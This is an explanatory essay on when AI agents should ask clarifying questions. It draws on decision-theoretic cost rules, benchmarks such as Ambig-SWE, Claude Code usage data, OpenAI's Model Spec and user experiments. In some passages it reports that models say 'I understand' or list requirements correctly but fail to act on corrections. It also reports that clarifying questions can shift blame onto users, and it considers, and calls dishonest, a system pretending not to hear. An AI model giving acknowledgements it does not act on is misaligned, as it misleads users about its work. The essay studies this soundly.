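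The conclusion also has a weakness, because people don't always ask when they should. An assistant that copied the Minecraft builders, for example, would repeat their oversights. A safer conclusion is that an assistant should ask whenever asking is likely to cause less trouble than guessing. Human conversation is then useful as evidence of how much trouble each causes.

While developing spoken assistants at Microsoft around 2000, Tim Paek and Eric Horvitz worked on how a computer could make this comparison. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) describes people as weighing the trouble of asking now against the trouble of sorting out a misunderstanding later. *Grounding Criterion* (Horvitz and Paek, 2000) proposes using decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to determine when understanding is good enough to move on.

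### A rule for when to ask

Horvitz had already built such a comparison into LookOut, the scheduling assistant he describes in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask her, or open her calendar and fill in an appointment.

If *p* is the probability that she wants an appointment, the expected value of acting is

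EU(act) = *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

where *u* is the value of each outcome to her. Horvitz calculates the expected values of asking and of doing nothing in the same way. If she wants the appointment, acting straight away is usually better than asking, because she doesn't have to reply. If she doesn't want it, a question is usually less of a nuisance than an unwanted calendar window. So LookOut does nothing when *p* is low, asks when it is in the middle, and acts when it is high. The thresholds move with the circumstances. An unwanted window bothers a user more if she is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should then be surer before opening one.

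An agent with instructions to clean up a folder can't just do nothing, so it has to choose between guessing and asking. A simplified version of the rule needs four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the agent's best reading is right.
- *L* is the loss if it acts on a wrong reading.
- *C* is the cost of asking.
- *e* is the chance that asking fails to help, so that the agent still acts on a wrong reading. The user might misunderstand the question, for example.

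The expected cost of guessing is (1 − *p*)*L*, and the expected cost of asking is *C* + *eL*. Asking is therefore cheaper when

(1 − *p* − *e*)*L* > *C*

The left side is the loss that a question prevents on average, and the right side is what the question costs.

Suppose the agent estimates an 80% chance that "clean up" means deleting the old drafts. Asking takes a minute of the user's time and fails to help 5% of the time. A wrong guess takes her three minutes to fix if the agent copied the files before deleting them, and an hour if it didn't. These numbers, and those for the stated assumption below, are invented for illustration.

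A stated assumption is a third option. Suppose the message "I took 'clean up' to mean deleting the old drafts" takes 0.1 minutes to read, and the user has a 70% chance of catching a wrong reading. Correcting it then takes one minute if there are copies and five if there aren't. If she misses it, she bears the full loss. With *K* as the cost of correction, the expected cost is

0.1 + (1 − *p*)(0.7*K* + 0.3*L*)

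| Response | Expected cost if the agent copies the files first | Expected cost if it deletes them |
|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | 0.6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Question | 1.15 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Stated assumption | 0.42 minutes | 4.4 minutes |

The agent is equally unsure in both columns, but asking loses the most time of any option when there are copies and the least when there aren't. With these values of *p*, *e* and *C*, asking is better than a silent guess once a mistake would lose more than about 6.7 minutes.

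### How far to trust the numbers

The result for deletion is close. If the user caught 75% of wrong readings instead of 70%, stating the assumption would lose 3.85 minutes, which is less than asking the question would lose.

When she reads the message also matters. A five-minute correction assumes that she can still recover the drafts, perhaps from the bin. If the agent has already emptied the bin, noticing the mistake doesn't help her, and stating the assumption takes 12.1 minutes of her time, slightly more than saying nothing. If the agent announces the deletion and waits before deleting anything, a correction might take only a minute, and the total would fall to 3.84 minutes. Paek and Horvitz include this among their system's options as "Declare intention before action".

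The agent also has to estimate *p*, and it may be overconfident. When a wrong deletion loses the user an hour, asking is better than guessing silently only if *p* is below about 0.93. An agent that estimated *p* at 0.97 would go ahead, and if the true figure were 0.8, the user would lose 12 minutes on average instead of the 4 lost by asking. The same overconfidence would do no harm when there are copies, because guessing is the better choice there anyway. A developer who doubts the agent's estimates could therefore make it confirm every permanent deletion, however sure it is.

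The agent may not know *L* either. The seven-year rule, for example, could make the loss from a deletion far greater than an hour. *L* also depends on the exact action the agent is about to take. In *On the Utility of Decision-Theoretic Hidden Subdialog*, Paek and Horvitz contrast a system that mishears the answer to "Would you like to view the next email message?" with one that mishears the answer to "Would you like a clean install?" of the operating system. The first mistake is easy to correct, while the second is almost irreversible. They admit that putting values on outcomes is one of the main difficulties with their approach.

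### Who pays for a question

The third premise is that communicating takes assistants and their users about as much time and effort as it takes people in conversation. One large difference is that, with an assistant, the user does nearly all the work that matters. A colleague who asks "Archive the drafts?" has to think of the question and say it, which gives her a reason not to ask about everything. A model can write ten questions almost as easily as one, but the user has to read them all. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word message about the possible meanings of "clean up" would take the user two minutes to read, twice as long as asking takes in the folder example.

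Repeated questions also become more annoying. *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding* (Paek and Horvitz, 1999) describes a prototype called the Bayesian Receptionist, which handled requests such as calling a shuttle bus. The prototype gave each further question about the same request a larger penalty than the one before, and Paek and Horvitz suggest that the penalty might rise exponentially.

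They also asked 104 people at Stanford to imagine a receptionist who hadn't understood them. People preferred "I'm sorry, can you repeat that?" to "I'm sorry, I need more information." Paek and Horvitz even consider having the system pretend it hadn't heard when it hadn't understood, because this would irritate people less, but that would be dishonest. An assistant that reads typed text can't honestly ask the user to repeat something, so its questions will usually require the user to think.

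### When the user has gone

People normally stay in a conversation until it ends. In one scenario for the Receptionist, a user notices that her shuttle has arrived and leaves while the system is waiting for her answer. The system "knocks" on the glass of its display, waits ten seconds, and sighs after inferring that the conversation is probably over.

People often delegate a long task to an agent so that they can leave. If the agent asks its question at two o'clock and the user returns at five, answering still takes her a minute, but work on the folder has been held up for three hours. That may not matter if the audit is next week, but if it is the next morning, the delay could do her more harm than a wrong guess about where to put the files.

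LookOut's questions disappeared if the user ignored them, and they stayed on the screen longer if the user was more likely to want an appointment. This was safe because LookOut did nothing if the user didn't answer. An agent waiting for permission to delete the drafts shouldn't treat silence as a yes.

### Memory and defaults

A colleague who asks once what "clean up" means will usually remember the answer, but whether an assistant does depends on how its developers have set it up. If it forgets, and the user makes the same request every month, the one-minute question takes twelve minutes over a year. The user could avoid this by putting the answer in the assistant's permanent instructions, but only if she knows that it forgets. An assistant that does remember may apply last year's answer after the firm has changed its rule.

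A developer also has to choose one default for many people. Suppose 1,000 users make the folder request, 800 of them mean "delete", and there are no copies. If the agent always guesses "delete", 200 people lose an hour each, or 12,000 minutes in total. If it always asks, everyone spends a minute and about 50 people still lose an hour, for a total of 4,000 minutes. Asking takes much less time overall, but most users didn't need the question, and they may complain about it more than the others give thanks for avoiding a loss.

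Users also differ in how much an interruption bothers them and how much a mistake would harm them. One user has backups and hates interruptions, while another has no backups and no deadline. Horvitz let LookOut's users choose their own thresholds for asking and acting, or set values for the outcomes and have the program calculate the thresholds. A colleague can adjust in this way after working with someone for a few weeks. Most users would find a setting such as "always check before deleting" easier to choose than a probability, and it would cover the most harmful mistakes.

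### Early and late answers

A question also becomes less useful as an agent gets further into a task. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly this happens. They removed information from 84 agent tasks and supplied it at different points, in a message that might begin "By the way, I should have mentioned". The agents couldn't ask for it. The figures below are the percentages of cases in which a model succeeded at least once in three attempts. "Input" is information about which data to use.

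| What was missing | Never supplied | 10% of the way through | 50% | 90% | In the request from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, in short tasks with software tools | 40 | 78 | 44 | 39 | 80 |
| Input, in short tasks with software tools | 33 | 46 | 36 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, in code repair | 46 | 86 | 67 | 71 | 83 |
| Input, in code repair | 63 | 100 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| Constraint, in code repair | 56 | 81 | 74 | 68 | 81 |

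In the short tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it halfway through hardly helped. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means the first or second action.

Gulati and colleagues claim in their abstract that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The results for late input in the short tasks fit this claim, but the code-repair results contradict it, because even information arriving 90% of the way through was better than none. In a third set of tasks, based in a simulated company, the timing of the goal made no reliable difference, probably because the agents usually failed even with full instructions. Many of the groups were also small, with only 18 combinations of task and model behind the first row. The general advice to settle the goal early still seems sound, but the exact percentages will probably vary with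 the kind of work.

Agents that were free to choose usually asked late or not at all. Gulati and colleagues ran another 300 sessions in the simulated company and let the agents question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Sonnet succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%. The researchers suggest Sonnet's questions may have been better, but the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that.

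### Grouped questions and useful waiting

An agent can still ask early if it first looks through the folder without changing anything, which takes seconds and requires nothing from the user. It might infer from an existing archive where old drafts go, and learn from a file of office rules how long to keep them. It then needs to ask only about what it couldn't find out.

The assistant can also ask several questions in one message. Suppose the user needs a minute to return to the chat and half a minute to answer each question. Three questions asked at different times would take her four and a half minutes, but three in one message would take two and a half. This works best when the answers don't depend on each other. If she might want the drafts left alone, the assistant has little reason to ask in the same message which archive to use. Asking that later, only if it still matters, may save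 her more time in reading than the extra message takes.

While it waits, the agent can do work that is easy to undo. It can list old drafts or prepare an index, and if it is fairly sure the user wants the files sorted, it can sort copies. Horvitz similarly recommends that a system do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week.

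Some of this work may turn out to be useless, but it uses computer time rather than the user's. A greater risk is that the agent will keep relying on it after the user answers. The models Laban and colleagues tested relied too heavily on their earlier attempts, so an agent that has spent an hour preparing to sort by client might not fully switch when she says "by date".

### Can agents tell when to ask?

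Agents often benefit from the answers when they ask questions, but they are less reliable at recognising when they need to ask, so one part of the fourth premise has much better support than the other.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested both with 500 real reports of software faults. GPT-4o shortened each report, leaving out important details. The agent had to fix the fault with the full report, with only the short one, or with the short one and a chance to ask questions. When the agent could ask questions, GPT-4o played a user who had the full report and also knew which files needed changing. If the report didn't contain the answer, the simulated user said it didn't have the information.

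Asking improved results for all six models, by as much as 74% compared with the short report alone. When it could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. However, the instructions required the agents to ask, so the results don't show whether they would have asked on their own.

In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave the agents either the full or the short report and let them decide whether to ask questions. They tried three levels of encouragement. At the mildest level, they told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, and at the strongest, they told it that questions were critical to success.

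| Model | Missed a needed question, mild | Asked needlessly, mild | Missed a needed question, strong | Asked needlessly, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

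Strong encouragement made Sonnet 4 better at both, but it made Llama ask about almost everything. DeepSeek asked less when the researchers encouraged it more, and Qwen never asked. So the same sentence in an agent's instructions could help with one model and be useless or harmful with another.

The quality of the questions also varied. Qwen asked about six per task when it had to and Sonnet 4 asked about four, but they gained nearly the same amount of information. The two Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked about what the software should do. Qwen and DeepSeek asked straight away, including about things they could have found in the code. Many of DeepSeek's questions were too technical for the user to answer, so its questions had a high *e* in terms of the rule.

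These results probably make asking look easier than it is. The shortened reports left out more detail than most vague reports people write, so the gaps should have been fairly easy to spot. The simulated user was also always available and never lost patience. Newer models may do better, though, since none of the six came out after 2025. *ClarEval* (2026) makes coding tasks unclear by leaving things out, removing constraints or replacing precise terms with vague ones, and measures how efficiently an agent clears them up. It also tells the agent to ask if the instructions are ambiguous, so it tests how well agents ask when told to.

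*It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that models can learn from transcripts alone when to ask. Alice tells Bob that magpies are building a nest outside. Bob could say "Awesome!" or "I saw that", but he says "Building what?" His reply depends on what he understood, which the transcript doesn't record. A model that learns from such conversations is like someone overhearing them. It can learn what people's questions look like, but not whether it needs to ask one itself. Training that rewards useful questions, which *Asking What Matters* (2026) applies to software tasks, might avoid this problem.

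Even an agent that judges its own uncertainty well might not think to ask about something like the seven-year rule. A routine question before any deletion, such as "Do you have to keep any of these?", doesn't depend on the agent noticing anything.

### Agents in everyday use

Agents that people use for real work stop to ask questions. In early 2026, Anthropic published a study of its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to CFA UK, which reposted Anthropic's summary. The software company Cosmic reports that Claude asked on 16.4% of turns and people interrupted on 7.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude also asked more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest. The sample was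 500,000 interactive sessions, according to a figure caption that MarketNews reproduces.

The 16.4% covers more than unclear requests. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* lists the most common reasons for stopping as offering a choice between approaches (35%), gathering diagnostic information (21%) and clarifying vague requests (13%). If these shares also hold for the most complex tasks, Claude asked about a vague request in roughly 2% of turns on those tasks, which is close to the rate in the chat logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied. Including offers of a choice between approaches raises the figure to about 8%, and some of those offers probably resembled "Should I archive the drafts or delete them?"

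Comparing questions with interruptions doesn't show that Claude asks enough. People can interrupt only if they are watching, and according to CFA UK's copy of the summary, full automatic approval rises from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among experienced ones. The reasons people interrupt may be more informative. Darwin AI reports that 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context, some of which Claude could presumably have asked for first. To find out how often it should have asked and didn't, someone would need to check the sessions for wrong guesses, including ones that users never noticed.

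### What OpenAI and Anthropic recommend

The Model Spec is a public document that OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. A 2024 version included the guideline "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to *On OpenAI’s Model Spec*. By February 2025, according to *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, the guideline had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Under the newer wording, a model can sometimes state an assumption instead of asking a question, as in the folder example when there are copies.

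The version of 27 October 2025 includes an example much like the shared folder, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). Under this guidance, the assistant should work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user intends, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Like the decision rule, this makes the need to ask depend on the action. The agent should ask before deleting the drafts, because that depends heavily on what "clean up" means, but it can list them under any reading. The model must still judge how much doubt makes a question appropriate, and the *Ambig-SWE* results show how differently models can judge that.

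Judging by reports of its study, Anthropic puts more weight on whether the model recognises when it is unsure. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do* says that the company stressed training models to recognise uncertainty. Darwin AI adds that Anthropic trains Claude to ask for help when it is unsure, and encourages other developers to do the same. This training should help when Claude detects two possible meanings of "clean up".

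## What a clarifying exchange leads users to believe

Suppose Claude notices that a user's request has two possible meanings and asks, "Should I archive the old drafts or delete them?" The user says "Archive them", and Claude replies that it understands. The user now has good reason to think Claude won't delete the drafts. She may also conclude that it has understood the rest of her request, and so read its report less carefully. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on how much she can infer about Claude's overall understanding from the question it asked.

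### What a colleague's question shows

Suppose Sam, her colleague, asks, "Should last year's drafts stay where the auditors can see them?" He could hardly ask this without knowing that the folder holds drafts from several years and that the auditors may want some of them. As Dingemanse and colleagues pointed out, a listener who asks about one part of a remark also signals that he understood the rest.

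The user can also hold Sam to the answer she gave him. If she says yes and he moves the drafts anyway, he can't claim nobody told him, and he will have to explain himself to someone he works with every day. That gives him a reason to listen to her answer and remember it.

Some questions show much less understanding. "When do you need it by?" suits almost any request, so Sam could ask it without having understood anything about the folder. A question is strong evidence of understanding only if someone who hadn't understood would be unlikely to ask it.

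### Questions without understanding

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described an MIT program that held typed conversations by applying rules to keywords in the user's sentences. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, it could turn "I am blah" into "How long have you been blah" whatever "blah" meant. When no rule fitted, it used phrases such as "I see". The "I am blah" rule would turn "I am worried about Friday's audit" into "How long have you been worried about Friday's audit?", although the program had no information about audits.

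Weizenbaum later explained that he needed a setting where ignorance wouldn't destroy the illusion of understanding. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes his example of a psychiatrist who asks a patient about the fishing fleet in San Francisco. The patient doesn't wonder why such a clever man knows nothing about it, because psychiatrists ask questions to hear what the patient will say.

Current models' questions usually depend much more closely on the request. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gave Gemini, GPT and Claude models instructions for placing coloured blocks, some of which left out a colour or a number. The models asked 168 questions, and all but four were about the kind of detail that was missing. One instruction called for a row of three yellow blocks with two more on top of the leftmost one, and all three models asked what colour the two should be. Asking that requires interpreting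 "yellow" as applying only to the row. So when a model asks about a detail that is actually missing, the question is some evidence that it has interpreted that part of the request correctly. It is weaker evidence for a long request with many requirements, because these instructions were short and the gaps were easy to find.

### Saying it and doing it

Users also expect an assistant to act on what it says it has understood. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) tested this with conversations in which a user adds, changes and withdraws requirements, for example by asking for bullet points and later dropping them. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to list which requirements were still in force and which had been withdrawn. The list was exactly right 92% of the time in conversations like those the model was trained on.

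The trained model met 94% of the requirements still in force, compared with 80% for the original model. But it also kept following 26% of the withdrawn ones, up from 11%. It could correctly report that the user no longer wanted bullet points and then use them anyway, so an accurate list of requirements was poor evidence that the model would act on all of them. Further training on examples of this mistake cut the share of withdrawn requirements it followed to 4%, so developers can reduce the problem, at least in small models.

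*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure. In its example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant writes it for a board meeting. The user explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a product launch failed. The assistant acknowledges this and adds the causes, but the memo still reads like a board paper.

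In tests, two Gemini 2.5 models acknowledged the user's correction in 93.5% of coding tasks but revised their work in only 86.4%. In writing tasks, they acknowledged the correction in 84.0% and revised their work in 94.3%. Another copy of Gemini scored the results, so the exact figures are uncertain, but how often the models acknowledged a correction was a poor guide to how often they acted on it. An assistant's "I understand" is therefore weak evidence that it will act on a correction, and the chatbots in Shaikh and colleagues' logs used such acknowledgements far more often than people did.

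### An experiment with planted faults

*Is That Clear?* tested whether an assistant's questions change how carefully people check its answers. The researchers recruited 180 people online and gave each person three of six everyday decisions: choosing earbuds, a smart lock, an apartment, or a car; planning a night in New York; and arranging dinner for a group. Each decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and an open choice. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

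Half the participants got a response straight away, with the open choices made at random. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, which covered two of the three parts, and then got a response based on their answers. In both groups, each person saw one response that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, someone who had chosen to fit the lock herself might read about doing so with a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch every fault by comparing the response with the requirements shown beside the chat.

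| Measure | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Average time then spent evaluating it | 81 seconds | 60 seconds | Yes |
| Responses for which people opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |
| Sound responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
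| Confidence in using a faulty response, out of 100 | 57 | 63 | No |
| Faults that people named when asking for changes | 38% | 30% | No |
| Faults that people later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% | No |
| Feeling that the assistant understood what mattered, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Felt need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |

The four results that weren't significant were all in the direction of less checking or more confidence after questions. The experiment may have been too small to confirm them, or they may be due to chance. The groups also didn't differ significantly in their general trust in the assistant or in how much effort they said they needed to evaluate a response. Yet 81% of those who had answered questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final response more. Their belief seems to have been about the particular answer rather than the assistant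 in general.

The questions also did some good. People who had answered them were more satisfied, and they asked for changes to suit their preferences less often (in 11% of responses, compared with 19%).

People seem to have become more willing to accept any response after clarifying questions, which is partly reasonable because the responses suited them better. The acceptance figures don't show that people became worse at telling sound responses from faulty ones. They accepted sound responses 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones without questions, and 24 points more often with questions.

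### Why faults went unchallenged where the assistant had asked

The extra acceptance was mostly of responses with faults in the parts the assistant had asked about, which a general readiness to accept doesn't explain. After questions, people accepted 60% of faulty responses when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about and 43% when it was in the other part. People who got no questions accepted 39%. After questions, people also named 23% of the faults in the parts they had discussed, compared with 37% of the others. They didn't spend significantly less time on the responses with faults in the discussed parts, and the share of faults they later said they had noticed didn't differ significantly (37% and 43%).

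One explanation is that the exchange made those parts feel settled. The participant had said she would fit the lock herself, the response told her how, and she saw no reason to check the response against the deadline again. In Clark and Schaefer's terms, she and the assistant had met the grounding criterion for her preference, and she took that as enough to accept the whole paragraph.

Alternatively, people may have looked less closely at paragraphs that matched their choices, regardless of how the assistant had learned them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because only the discussed parts reliably matched what participants wanted. Adding a group that received a response matching their preferences without being asked anything could help. Familiarity may also have contributed, since people who had already thought about fitting the lock could read that paragraph faster.

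Clarifying questions may leave users better off even if they make users less careful. Suppose 20 in every 100 responses are faulty when the assistant doesn't ask. At the acceptance rates in the experiment, users would accept about eight of them. If questions cut the number of faulty responses to 15, users would still accept about eight, because they accept a larger share of faulty responses after being asked questions. So questions would have to prevent more than a quarter of the faults to reduce the number that users accept. The experiment couldn't test whether they do, because both groups received the same number of faults by design.

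The conditions also differed from ordinary use. The researchers had prepared the responses in advance and assigned the decisions, so nobody bore the consequences of choosing the wrong lock. Two in three responses contained a fault, which is probably far more than most users encounter. Someone choosing a real apartment would probably check the rent more carefully, but might also check less after a long run of good answers.

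### The robot that said "Got it"

An earlier study found a similar problem with short confirmations. In *Collaborative Effort towards Common Ground in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue*, Chai, She and colleagues (2014) had each of 24 people teach a small robot secret names for six of the ten everyday objects on a table in front of them both. The task ended when the person believed the robot knew all six names. The researchers controlled how many of the objects the robot could recognise.

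In half the conversations, the robot made little effort. When it was confident that it had found the right object, it pointed and said something like "Got it". When it was less sure, it asked "I think I see it, is that correct?" In the other half, the robot made more effort. When it was confident, it also described what it saw, as in "Sure, the orange bottle is Eric". When it was less sure, it asked whether a particular orange bottle was Eric.

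In 31 of the 48 conversations where the robot made little effort, people came to believe that it knew all six names, compared with 12 of the 48 where it described what it saw. They were often wrong. When the robot couldn't recognise most of the objects and made little effort, people who thought they had finished had taught it an average of 2.4 names correctly, compared with 3.7 when it described what it saw. When it could recognise most of the objects, the description made almost no difference (3.5 and 3.7).

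Chai and colleagues conclude that the descriptions revealed mistakes that "Got it" had hidden. That is likely, but it may not explain the whole difference in belief. When the robot talked more, it also had more trouble working out which object a phrase referred to, and the researchers stopped a conversation if the robot learned nothing for three minutes. Some people may therefore have failed to finish because the robot was confused, rather than because they had realized its confirmations were misleading.

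The evidence that descriptions led to more correct names is also modest. In the main trials, the effect of the robot's effort fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers then repeated the unfinished tasks with a person correcting the robot's language processing. When the robot couldn't recognise most of the objects, it learned an average of 4.5 names with descriptions and 3.3 without. When it could recognise most of them, describing them didn't help. These averages come from only 28 conversations.

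An assistant can likewise state a specific assumption that the user of the shared folder can correct. If it says "I'm treating the 40 files last edited before January as old drafts", she can object that some of them are final versions. If it only asks whether to archive or delete files, she learns about one gap in its understanding but little about what else it has assumed.

### Blame and embarrassment

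A person who asks a colleague a question takes a small social risk, since they may look as though they weren't listening or don't know how the office works. The wording can also affect who seems to be at fault. "Sorry?" suggests that the person asking missed something, while "What?" can suggest that the colleague was unclear. This risk gives people a reason to save their questions for things that matter. An assistant can apologise in every message without embarrassment, so its questions don't show that it considered the answer important.

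Assistants can also benefit from having no reputation to protect in the conversation. The operators in Skantze's experiment admitted only about a third of their complete failures to understand, but a developer could have an assistant report every failure it detects.

Sam's question also makes him partly responsible for what happens next. If the user tells him to delete the drafts and he knows the firm must keep them for seven years, she will expect him to say so. If he says nothing, their manager will probably blame both of them.

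Suppose an assistant asks an employee "Should I archive the old drafts or delete them?", she answers "Delete them", and her firm needs the drafts two years later. The chat log records her choice, so she may take most of the blame. Yet the assistant presented deletion as an ordinary option and didn't mention that the firm might have a rule against it. If the assistant had deleted the drafts without asking, people would more readily have blamed it or the company that supplied it. A clarifying question can therefore protect the supplier from blame even when it does little to protect the user.

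How often blame shifts this way is unknown. Participants in *Is That Clear?* answered questions about trust, satisfaction and effort, but not about who was at fault. A similar experiment could show people the consequences of a bad recommendation and test whether an earlier clarifying question changes whom they blame.

Developers can already make the exchange fairer by having the assistant state what it knows about the consequences when it asks. It could ask, "Should I archive the old drafts or delete them? I can't restore them if I delete them, and I don't know whether your firm has to keep them." The user can still choose deletion, but she would have some of the information a careful colleague would have given her.

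### Restating the requirements

An assistant could also repeat all of the user's requirements before answering. In the smart-lock example, the participant would then see the one-week deadline just before she read about the two-week bracket. But participants already had the requirements beside the chat, and those who had answered questions still accepted about half of the faulty responses. Repeating the requirements might help little, and could strengthen the impression that the assistant had dealt with all of them.

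The restatement may also be wrong. When Varshney and Yadav had the untrained Llama model write out the user's requirements before each answer, its list was exactly right only 0.3% of the time. Its answers met 59% of the requirements that still applied, compared with 79% when it answered without writing a list. Larger models would probably write better lists.

What goes on the list matters too. In another test, the researchers supplied the correct list themselves. The model followed 33% of the withdrawn requirements when the list included them under an instruction not to follow them, and 8% when the list left them out.

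A more useful list would compare each requirement with the finished work, as in "Installed within one week: no, the bracket takes two weeks." The assistant would have to produce this list by checking its recommendation after writing it. *Is That Clear?* suggests that assistants apply extra checks to the parts they have asked about, since users are least likely to catch faults there. The paper didn't test this, but such checks have the advantage of not relying on the user's attention.

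The assistant should also use the answer it gets properly. In a small test by Lin and colleagues, models that went straight ahead committed to a wrong reading 40% of the time, and models that listed their assumptions did so 27% of the time. Models that asked first never did, but their finished work still contained traces of the wrong reading. Those traces disappeared only when the model asked first and then produced the work afresh from the clarified request. Using the answer this way gives users better grounds for their confidence, though it doesn't make them more careful.

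### Showing the plan

A plan can reveal assumptions that a question leaves out. If the assistant writes "1. Find drafts older than a year. 2. Move them to the archive. 3. Sort the remaining files by client", the user can see that it has chosen a cut-off date and a way of sorting that she never mentioned. But she may approve the plan without much thought because it looks sensible.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of making people think harder about an assistant's plans. In the study, 214 people reviewed an assistant's plan and draft for writing tasks. One group had to look for the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth got no prompt.

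Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing the mental effort people reported. Adding the question about changing a step seemed no better and possibly worse. In separate interviews with 12 people, users found that question more helpful than looking for assumptions, so developers who rely on users' opinions might choose the less effective prompt. The experiment compared ways of reviewing a plan, so it doesn't show whether a plan with no prompt is better than no plan.

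For the folder, the prompt could be as simple as "What does this plan assume about which files you need to keep?" That might remind the user to look up the firm's rule.

### Marking what nobody has checked

The assistant can also say which parts of its work are uncertain. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research in which people relied less on wrong answers that included wording such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the phrasing. Adding an explanation is riskier. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when sources were provided or when the explanation contradicted itself.

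Checking sources reveals only some mistakes. In *Is That Clear?*, every paragraph accurately reported its sources, even when it broke a requirement. A participant who opened the source for the lock's bracket would have confirmed the two-week delivery time, but would still have had to remember the deadline to notice the problem. In a pilot study with 21 people, six caught a broken requirement, but only one caught a statement that contradicted its source.

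A general warning may not be enough either. At the end of the main experiment, the researchers explained each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants had kept 92% of the faulty paragraphs where they reported noticing nothing, 90% of those where they had only suspected a problem, and 24% of those where they said they had noticed the specific fault. Some may have remembered noticing more than they did, but a vague suspicion seems to have made almost no difference to what they accepted.

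This is a reason to prefer a specific note to a general one. If the assistant writes "I may have made mistakes", the user of the shared folder won't know what to check, and she will probably stop reading the note after a few jobs. But if it writes "I haven't checked how long your firm has to keep these drafts", she can look that up before Friday.
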